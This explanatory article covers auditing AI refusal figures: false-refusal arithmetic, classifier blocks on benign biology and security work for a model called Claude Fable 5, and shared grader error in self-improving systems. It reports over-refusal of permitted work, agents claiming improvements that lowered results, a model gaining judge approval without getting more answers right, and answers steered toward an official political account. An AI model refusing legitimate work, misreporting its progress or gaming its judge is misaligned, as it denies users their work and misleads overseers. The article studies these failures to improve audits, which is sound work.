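Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions in a month. It blocks 4% of them, or 40,000, and 0.1% of all sessions, or 1,000, are harmful. Even if it blocks every harmful session, the other 39,000 blocks, or 97.5% of the total, are false. The share is higher if the assistant misses any harmful sessions. In general, if a system blocks a share *b* of sessions and a smaller share *h* is harmful, at least 1 − *h*/*b* of its blocks are false.

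The owner could still truthfully report that it blocks "under 5% of sessions". Suppose also that 50,000 of the sessions concern biology, that 500 of these are harmful, and that the assistant blocks 30,000 of them, including all the harmful ones. The same month then produces these rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sessions among all sessions | 40,000 / 1,000,000 | 4% |
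| Blocked sessions among harmless sessions | 39,000 / 999,000 | 3.9% |
| False blocks among all blocks | 39,000 / 40,000 | 97.5% |
| Blocked sessions among harmless biology sessions | 29,500 / 49,500 | 59.6% |

A biology teacher deciding whether to use the assistant needs the last rate, while someone who wants help with tax returns may never have a request blocked. A session with five blocked requests counts only once, so a rate per session doesn't measure how often the assistant interrupts people's work. If blocks were spread at random across sessions, 56% of users with 20 sessions a month would have at least one. Blocks probably affect a smaller group repeatedly, because their work touches the blocked subjects.

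The 97.5% can mislead in the other direction, because harmful sessions are so rare. Blocking 40,000 sessions at random would catch about 40 harmful ones, and 99.9% of the blocks would be false. The hypothetical assistant catches 25 times as many harmful sessions, although its percentage of false blocks is almost the same. An auditor therefore needs to know how many harmful sessions the assistant missed as well as how many of its refusals were false.

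### Sampling for both kinds of error

A small sample is enough to estimate the number of false refusals. If experts review a random 400 of the 40,000 blocks and find that 97.5% are false, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points.

Missed harms are much harder to find. Suppose the experts also review 10,000 of the 960,000 answered sessions and find nothing harmful. The usual rule for a count of zero puts the upper 95% limit on the share of harmful sessions at about 3 in 10,000, so the assistant could still have missed 288, more than a quarter of all harmful sessions. The auditor can sample more heavily from answered sessions that the system nearly blocked, then weight the results by propensity, as in a random release. The auditor can also have experts write harmful requests and count how many the assistant answers. This gives a miss rate for those requests only, which may be easier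 or harder to recognise than real ones.

### Tests with only one kind of request

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports a study by Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. It covers 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Since all the requests came from defenders, the study treats every refusal as false. The overall rate was 12.2%, but it varied widely by task:

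| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The 12.2% refusal rate depends on how often students asked for each kind of help. If more of their requests had been for log analysis, the rate would have been lower, even with the same chance of refusal for each task. The rate also leaves out answers that were too vague to use. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a prompt contained words associated with attacks, so a good set of harmless requests has to include some that sound alarming.

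The study is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate security work, but it can't show whether the overall policy was too strict. An assistant that answered every request, including those from attackers, would get a perfect score on this dataset. The labels also depend on the setting, and the assistant couldn't verify that a user was a student in a contest. Raters who considered everyone who might send the same request could find some of the refusals reasonable.

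A benchmark with only harmful requests has the opposite flaw, because a model can get the top score by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that penalizes both harmful answers and needless refusals. The index combines five evaluations and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first.

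How much excessive refusal lowers a combined score depends on the weights and the type of mean. Suppose the score is an arithmetic mean that gives two thirds of the weight to the share of harmful requests refused and one third to the share of harmless requests answered. A model that refuses everything would score 66.7, while a model that refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones would score 65. A harmonic mean would give the first model zero, because it answers no harmless requests. An auditor should look at the two shares separately before relying on any combined score.

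The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. Starting with clear cases makes the labels more reliable, but a high score is weak evidence about how a model treats a virologist or a security engineer. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing a whole product with a model alone.

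### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a new set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for potential misuse. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". Users of the programming interface (API) got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

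According to the launch announcement, the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The announcement also said that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back. Both statements can be true if few sessions concern those subjects. But the 5% isn't an error rate, and to calculate one, an auditor would need to know how many of the flagged sessions were harmless.

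On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably benign. This "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. A classifier added before the model's return also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic was open about choosing to refuse harmless requests, but the per-session figure gave readers little idea of how many it refused.

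In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that "substantially reduces false positives". The figure it gave, about 85%, was the drop in biology-related fallbacks in the company's own testing across its products. Fallbacks include correct blocks as well as false ones, so the number of false refusals may have fallen by more or less than 85%. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, 50 of them rightly:

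| | Old classifier | New one, catching all harm | New one, missing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Rightly blocked | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| False refusals | 950 | 100 | 125 |
| Missed harms | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Both new classifiers reduce fallbacks by 85%, but one lets 25 harmful requests through. Even with the better one, two thirds of the remaining blocks are false. Switching the old classifier off for a random 85% of requests would also cut fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, meaning work that could help either a scientist or an attacker. An auditor would want to know how many of these requests the classifier missed and how many were tested.

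The share of blocks that count as false positives also depends on the definition. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use virology, toxicology and molecular design. A block can therefore count as correct even when it stops a drug researcher doing ordinary professional work. If experts reviewed 200 blocks and found 10 harmful requests, 70 dual-use ones and 120 plainly benign ones, 60% of the blocks would be false positives under Anthropic's definition. If all 70 dual-use requests were legitimate and blocking legitimate work also counted as an error, the share would be 95%.

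Anthropic evidently has some false-positive rates. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the rates in September 2026 were lowest for biology, distillation (copying the model's abilities) and the development of frontier language models. The page doesn't give the rates but ties them to billing, with users paying for requests blocked before any output in those three categories but not in the others. An auditor should ask for the rates, the definition of a false positive behind them and the labelled requests. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so a sample for outside raters would have to be drawn within that time.

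### What outside testers found

The fallback rate depended heavily on the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of those in a benchmark of realistic office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports a rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. These rates don't contradict the figure of "less than 5% of sessions", because benchmark tasks aren't a sample of what Anthropic's customers ask.

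Some of the blocked requests were clearly harmless. An unaffiliated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, reported that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 academic multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The result is only suggestive, because the test used 15 questions per subject and ran at one point in time. The overall block rate of 36% also depends on which subjects the tester picked, and 11 of the 43 blocks were on virology questions that the tester expected the classifier to flag.

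*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) is a stronger source. It tested the model through the API on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, and found refusal rates well above 5%. The refused MedQA questions covered anatomy, physiology and pharmacology that medical students have to know. On RareBench, the model most often refused standard cases of inherited metabolic disease.

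The researchers couldn't tell from outside whether the classifier Anthropic had described caused these refusals. It is the likelier explanation, because Anthropic said in August that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The August update changed that classifier, so the results may no longer hold. But LatchBio still found some refusals of harmless biology tasks in the successor model, Fable 5.1. Outside its biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started the analysis. A user who loses half-finished work is worse off than one who is refused immediately, although both refusals count as one block.

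Benchmark scores show what refusals can cost a user. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the model refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, that Vals ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives both versions:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
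| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (a mix of tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, the model dropped from second place to 94th. The 37.62-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least that share. The same policy made almost no difference on the overall index. An owner could accurately quote the overall result, and a critic could accurately quote the one for GPQA Diamond.

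The drop in score can understate the number of refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting fallbacks as failures lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 85.02% to 79.03%. That is a loss of 16 tasks out of 267, but 23 had needed a fallback. The other seven failed even with the fallback, so they counted as failures either way. All these figures describe older versions, since Anthropic now offers a later one, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

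### Refusals that a count can miss

A tester has to recognise a refusal before counting it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with invisible restrictions on developing frontier language models. It later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restrictions visible.

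A model can also stop refusing without becoming more forthcoming. Frank asked language models about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and paired each question with a similar one about a Western event, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre with the Kent State shootings. In one family of models, the refusal rate fell from 25% to 0% over three generations, while a measure of how strongly the answers promoted the official Chinese account rose to its maximum. An audit that counted only refusals would have reported a large improvement.

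A single AI judge measured steering, so small differences between models mean little. An early screen with eight prompts per condition suggested that many models treated Chinese subjects differently, but with 32 prompts the effect was concentrated in a few models developed in China. Even so, the fall to zero refusals is a good reason to check what replaced them.

After the blind labelling, raters should see the response and classify it as a full answer, an explicit refusal, an answer too vague to use, an answer from a fallback model, or a misleading answer. They should not change their first label for the request, because the response might influence their view of it. The auditor can then count how many harmless requests got a useful answer, whether or not the system recorded a refusal.

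### When many false refusals are worth it

Anthropic defends its broad biology classifier on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This can be a good argument even if nearly all the blocks are false. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the expected cost of answering a harmful request, and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

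*p* > *c*/(*c* + *H*)

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the system should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. This policy is right even though about 999 of every 1,000 refusals close to that threshold will be false.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between two classifiers for the hypothetical million sessions, 1,000 of which are harmful. The broad classifier blocks 40,000 sessions and misses 10 harmful ones, while the narrow one blocks 5,000 and misses 100.

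| | Broad classifier | Narrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 39,010 | 4,100 |
| Missed harms | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost if a missed harm costs 10,000 | 490,100 | 1,041,000 |
| Total cost if a missed harm costs 1,000 | 400,100 | 141,000 |

The broad classifier is better if a missed harm is weighted more than about 388 times as heavily as a false refusal. It makes 39,010 false refusals under any weighting. A catastrophic risk can justify a low threshold, but the wrongly refused requests are still harmless, and the owner needs their true count to decide. If the owner counted only 4,000 of them, the broad classifier's weighted total in the last row would be 50,000, and it would wrongly appear better than the narrow one.

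The costs assigned to each error also need checking. A fallback lowers the cost of a false refusal because the user still gets an answer, often a correct one. But that cost can be far more than 10 if a hospital's security team needs help during an attack. The cost of a missed harm depends on what the user could have done without the assistant, which is another counterfactual outcome. Anthropic made this comparison in June, after outside researchers had used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Refusing those requests would have prevented little harm, so an owner who cites catastrophic misuse should show that the blocked requests would give an attacker something unavailable elsewhere.

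## Keeping the audit independent of the system

An audit adds information only if it would probably have given a different answer had the self-grade been wrong. Even an outside firm with no stake in the result can fail this test. If it runs the lender's own default model on the 4,000 refused applicants, it will get 20% again and confirm the reported 400,000. The lender's own staff could do better by reporting the repayments from a random release. Outside control still matters because staff can shelve a bad result, but it doesn't stop an auditor from repeating the lender's mistake.

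### Shared error

A *shared error* is a mistake that the auditor's grader makes in common with the system's own grader. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the October 2026 paper on self-improving AI systems, expresses it in a formula. A "development judge" scores each proposed version, the system keeps the versions that score well, and a separate grader audits the result. If *u*(*c*) is the true quality of version *c*, the development judge's score is

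*r*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) + *b*(*c*) + *ε*(*c*)

Here *b* is the judge's systematic bias, such as a tendency to overrate long or plausible answers, and *ε* is random noise. The audit score is

*â*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) + *λb*(*c*) + *ξ*(*c*)

where *ξ* is the audit's own residual error and *λ* (lambda) measures how much of the judge's bias the audit shares. If the audit's errors have nothing to do with *b*, *λ* is 0. If the auditor uses the same judge in the same way, *λ* is 1.

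The paper's Proposition 2 assumes that *ξ* averages zero for every version the system could end up with. The expected gain in the audit, from the initial version to the final one, then differs from the expected true gain by exactly

*λ* × E[*b*(final) − *b*(initial)]

Suppose also that *λ* isn't negative, each accepted change raises *b* by at least some positive amount *δ*, and no change lowers *b*. Then the audit overstates the true gain by at least *λδ* times the expected number of accepted changes.

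For example, if the judge's bias grows by 10 points between the first version and the last, and *λ* is 0.7, the audit overstates the gain by 7 points. With a true gain of 3 points, the development judge would show a gain of 13 points and the audit a gain of 10. Bias would account for 70% of the gain in the audit, even though the audit would look strict because its figure is lower.

A constant bias cancels out of a gain but not out of a level, and most self-grades of refusals are levels. The lender's model puts the default rate at 20% when the true rate is 8%, a bias of 12 points. An outside model with a *λ* of 0.7 would estimate 16.4% and value the refusals at 256,000. The auditor would cut the lender's claim by more than a third but still miss that the refusals lose 80,000. The outside model's estimate would fall below the break-even rate of 10% only if its *λ* were less than one sixth.

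A model from another developer may still share the audited system's errors, although auditors often use one to avoid this. *Auditing the Product* cites an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three. Two credit-scoring companies could share an error in the same way if both had trained their models only on accepted borrowers.

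The same model can also share less of its bias when given a different prompt or task, which fits the earlier finding that models grade their own work more accurately in a new conversation. The auditor therefore has to measure *λ* against a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as real repayments, a software test or a panel of experts. Suppose experts find that 50% of a random sample of an assistant's refusals were justified, while the company's judge rates 75% as justified and the auditor's judge 60%. The judges' errors are 25 and 10 points, so *λ* is roughly 10/25, or 0.4. But if the experts worked from the company's own guidelines, they may share some of its bias, and the true *λ* would then be higher.

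When an audit panel includes the system's own grader, the auditor should report the result with and without that grader's scores. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the system of co-evolving agents and evaluators described earlier, the panel that scored mathematical proofs included the system's own grader. Without that grader's scores, the system lost its lead, scoring 4.03 against 4.08 for a human-designed version. The test material can also be a source of error. For a system called MASS, one of the two outside judges was the model that had written the test tasks. The judges' scores improved, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

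### Choosing a system by the scores that certify it

An audit can be too favourable even if no grader is biased. Suppose an assistant's refusal classifier makes the right decision on 80% of requests, and its owner tries 99 new versions that are exactly as good. The owner tests each one on a different random batch of 200 expert-labelled requests. Luck alone gives the results a standard deviation *σ* of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 points. If the owner switches whenever a new version beats the current one, it ends up with the highest of 100 results. *Auditing the Product* gives the expected false gain as

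*σ* × *m*₁₀₀ = 2.8 × 2.51 ≈ 7 points

where *m*₁₀₀ is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The owner would report a rise from 80% to about 87%, after about four successive "improvements", without having improved anything.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the owner tests all versions on the same 200 requests, an unusually easy batch raises every version's score, so the false gain is usually smaller.

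The remedy is to grade the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it. On a fresh batch of 200 requests, the winning classifier would score 80% on average. The owner can also run the whole selection procedure with shuffled labels, or with changes that can't help, to see how large a gain luck alone produces.

The lender faces this problem if it tries several cutoffs on its 707 released loans and then publishes the profit from the best one. It could instead split the loans at random beforehand, choose the cutoff on one half and grade it on the other. The margin of error would grow from 2 points to about 2.8, but choosing the best cutoff would no longer inflate the grade. If the lender adjusts its cutoff after a bad result, the auditor should grade the new cutoff on new cases, because the old ones influenced the adjustment.

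Of the 90 studies in *Auditing the Product* that describe their own systems as self-improving, 60% tested the final system on tasks that nobody had used for selection. The true share may be lower, since a human who coded a random sample found 45%. One coding agent, the Mendel Gödel Machine, improved its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks that guided its development, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate tests. The separate tests may have been harder, which could explain some of the difference.

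Fresh cases don't remove shared error. If the company's own judge grades them, *λ* is still 1.

### Two tests of outside checks

Two papers from 2026 tested what happens when something outside an AI agent decides whether its work is good enough. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more people to sign up. The visitors were simulated, and the simulator calculated sign-ups from features such as the page's size and the number of steps. The agent had no access to it. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, each in three runs of six rounds:

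| Who decided | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered sign-ups | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, by its own claim | 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the changes | 9 | 4 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement every time. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected three of the eight changes that would have helped, so it was too strict as well as too lenient. On another task, where anyone could check the requirements by reading the files, the same model accepted no useless changes. Park and Choi conclude that it failed on the first task because it couldn't see the sign-ups, however carefully it read.

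The evidence comes from a small pilot with one agent model. The simulator's result of zero was certain in advance because it accepted only changes that raised its own count. Park and Choi also chose how strongly each feature affected sign-ups, so the size of the gap applies only to their simulator. The stronger model's mistakes are more informative because the design didn't determine them. An auditor who reads the lender's refused files is in a similar position and can't see who would have repaid.

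An outside measure can be independent and still measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed an email verification step, the simulator counted the extra sign-ups as progress. The stronger model reasonably rejected the change because it would let in unverified users.

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, asked an agent to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. In one run, the agent's two serious candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference too small to mean anything. But in boreal forests, the higher-scoring candidate's score fell by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. A separate program asked a judge to review the results region by region, then rejected the higher-scoring candidate and accepted the other.

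That is one clean run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri present it as a demonstration without estimating how often such a check helps. The judge was the same model as the agent, so the two could easily share errors, but the judge had a separate role and a summary of the regional results. In a run without the outside program, an agent whose instructions already required regional checks also damaged the boreal regions, which is weak evidence that the separate role mattered. The regional results give the lender a reason to ask for grades by group. If its refusals gained 200,000 among restaurant owners and lost 150,000 among taxi drivers, the total of +50,000 would hide the loss among taxi drivers.

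### What each safeguard prevents

Setting the scoring rule before anyone sees the data stops the owner from choosing the definition with the best result. Park and Choi's study shows how much the definition can matter. Their draft plan counted an accepted change as a failure only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. They later also counted changes that lowered sign-ups, which makes sense because a loss is worse than no change. All three arrangements had a failure rate of zero under the original wording, but the agent's own claims failed 56% of the time under the new one. Park and Choi disclosed the change and gave both results, so readers can judge it, but they hadn't completed the step that would have formally frozen the plan.

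An append-only log lets the owner add entries, including corrections, but not change or delete existing ones. It prevents a lender from relabelling a refusal once it knows how the applicant did elsewhere, or from dropping refusals that look bad. A common way to enforce this uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text behind it. The program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If the lender sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every evening, the auditor can detect later changes to old entries because the fingerprints will no longer match.

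Such a log can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system logged every refusal. The auditor should compare the number of entries with a count from somewhere else, such as the web server that received the applications. Park and Choi also recommend append-only logs, based on their experience with one live system, but they didn't test them in their experiment.

Raters who don't know what the system decided can't defer to it. *Auditing the Product* used a similar precaution on its own data. An AI assistant coded the studies, and a human who hadn't seen its answers recoded 30 of them. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader settled each disagreement without knowing which answer came from whom, and sided with the human 174 times. The AI had also overstated how many studies tested their systems on tasks not used for selection. It put the share at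 66% of the 29 studies that stayed in the sample, while the settled answers put it at 41%. The third reader reviewed only the disagreements, so this step couldn't catch mistakes that the human and the AI had both made.

Releasing the raw data lets others recompute the grade under another rule and find mistakes that both the auditor and the owner missed. Kamat's published data and corrections made that possible for the token filters. A lender can't publish its applicants' files, and an assistant's owner can't publish private conversations, but both can release a table with one row per refusal, without names or text, and give vetted researchers confidential access to the rest. The table should include the group, the date, the system's version, the propensity, the outcome and the source of the outcome.

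The auditor should also choose which refusals to sample. Suppose the lender chooses the applicants for a release and picks only those who missed its cutoff by a lot. They default at 10%, so refusing them appears to break even, and the audit misses the 80,000 that the lender loses each year on applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff. The auditor should draw the sample from the complete log after the lender has closed it for the period, so that the lender can't treat the sampled cases differently when it first decides them.

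### What laws and pledges cover

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring outside audits of AI developers. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). By contrast, recent rules in California, New York and the European Union generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

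The Illinois audits probably won't cover most figures on refusals. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must write a framework that centres on catastrophic risk and measures to reduce it. If a developer lists a biology classifier among those measures, an auditor might check whether it stops dangerous requests, and could find harms it missed. A claim about how rarely the classifier blocks harmless requests would matter to the audit only if the developer had made it part of its compliance. The audit duty applies to large developers of frontier AI models, so the act doesn't cover a lender's model or a trading filter.

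California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for recognising auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency must write criteria for these auditors, called "independent verification organizations", by 1 January 2028. The company they assess may pay them market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it may not control their conclusions. The auditors must tell the agency which metrics and methods they propose to use. A developer could hire one to check its refusal figures, but it could also publish the figures unchecked.

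The independence criteria in SB 813 concern money, management and control. They don't cover the risk that the auditor's grader makes the same errors as the system it audits, so an auditor could meet all the criteria while grading refusals with the developer's own model. The agency could address this when it writes the detailed criteria.

On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A registry can make it easier to find a qualified auditor and harder for an unsuitable one to get work, but it doesn't by itself ensure that a developer's refusal figures are audited.

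The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The auditor could examine refusal figures if a company included them in its controls, but no court could make the company include them.

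ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic also committed in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could be well placed to check refusals, because they might see blocked requests that the company can't publish. Whether they check refusals will depend on their access to the logs and their freedom to choose a sample and publish results the company dislikes. The proposal behind the pledge was about slowing AI development, so refusal figures may not be a priority.

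### A one-page audit plan

The owner and the auditor first fix the claim and the scoring rule. The owner then closes the log for the period, and only after that does the auditor draw the sample. The table lists what the finished report must publish, with the invented lender's entries after a random release of 707 applicants. For an AI assistant, expert labels replace repayments, and the report also needs an estimate of the harmful requests the assistant answered.

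| What to publish | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| The claim and the full scoring rule, with the date on which the owner fixed them | Default means 90 days late within 24 months; one count per applicant; dated before the first release |
| All cases, refusals and exclusions | 10,000 applications, 4,000 refusals, no exclusions |
| The source of each outcome for refused cases | 707 observed, 3,293 estimated |
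| How the auditor drew the sample, and whether the owner followed the draw | Equal propensity for all 4,000; a list of draws and loans made |
| The grade, with its margin of error and both kinds of mistake | 8% would default, give or take 2 points; refusals worth −80,000, with a range of about −160,000 to 0 |
| The no-skill baseline under the same rule | 4,000 refusals by lot: −152,000 |
| Results by group | Narrow misses and clear misses separately |
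| How many versions or cutoffs the owner tried, and which cases it used to choose | The number of cutoffs; confirmation that the 707 loans played no part in the choice |
| Any model that graded cases, its relation to the system's own model, and its *λ* against real outcomes | None needed for the 707; the lender's model was 12 points too high |
| Who paid, who could edit or delay the report, and what access the owner refused | The contract terms and a list of refused requests |
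| The data, the log's fingerprints and all later corrections | One row per refusal without names; each correction dated |
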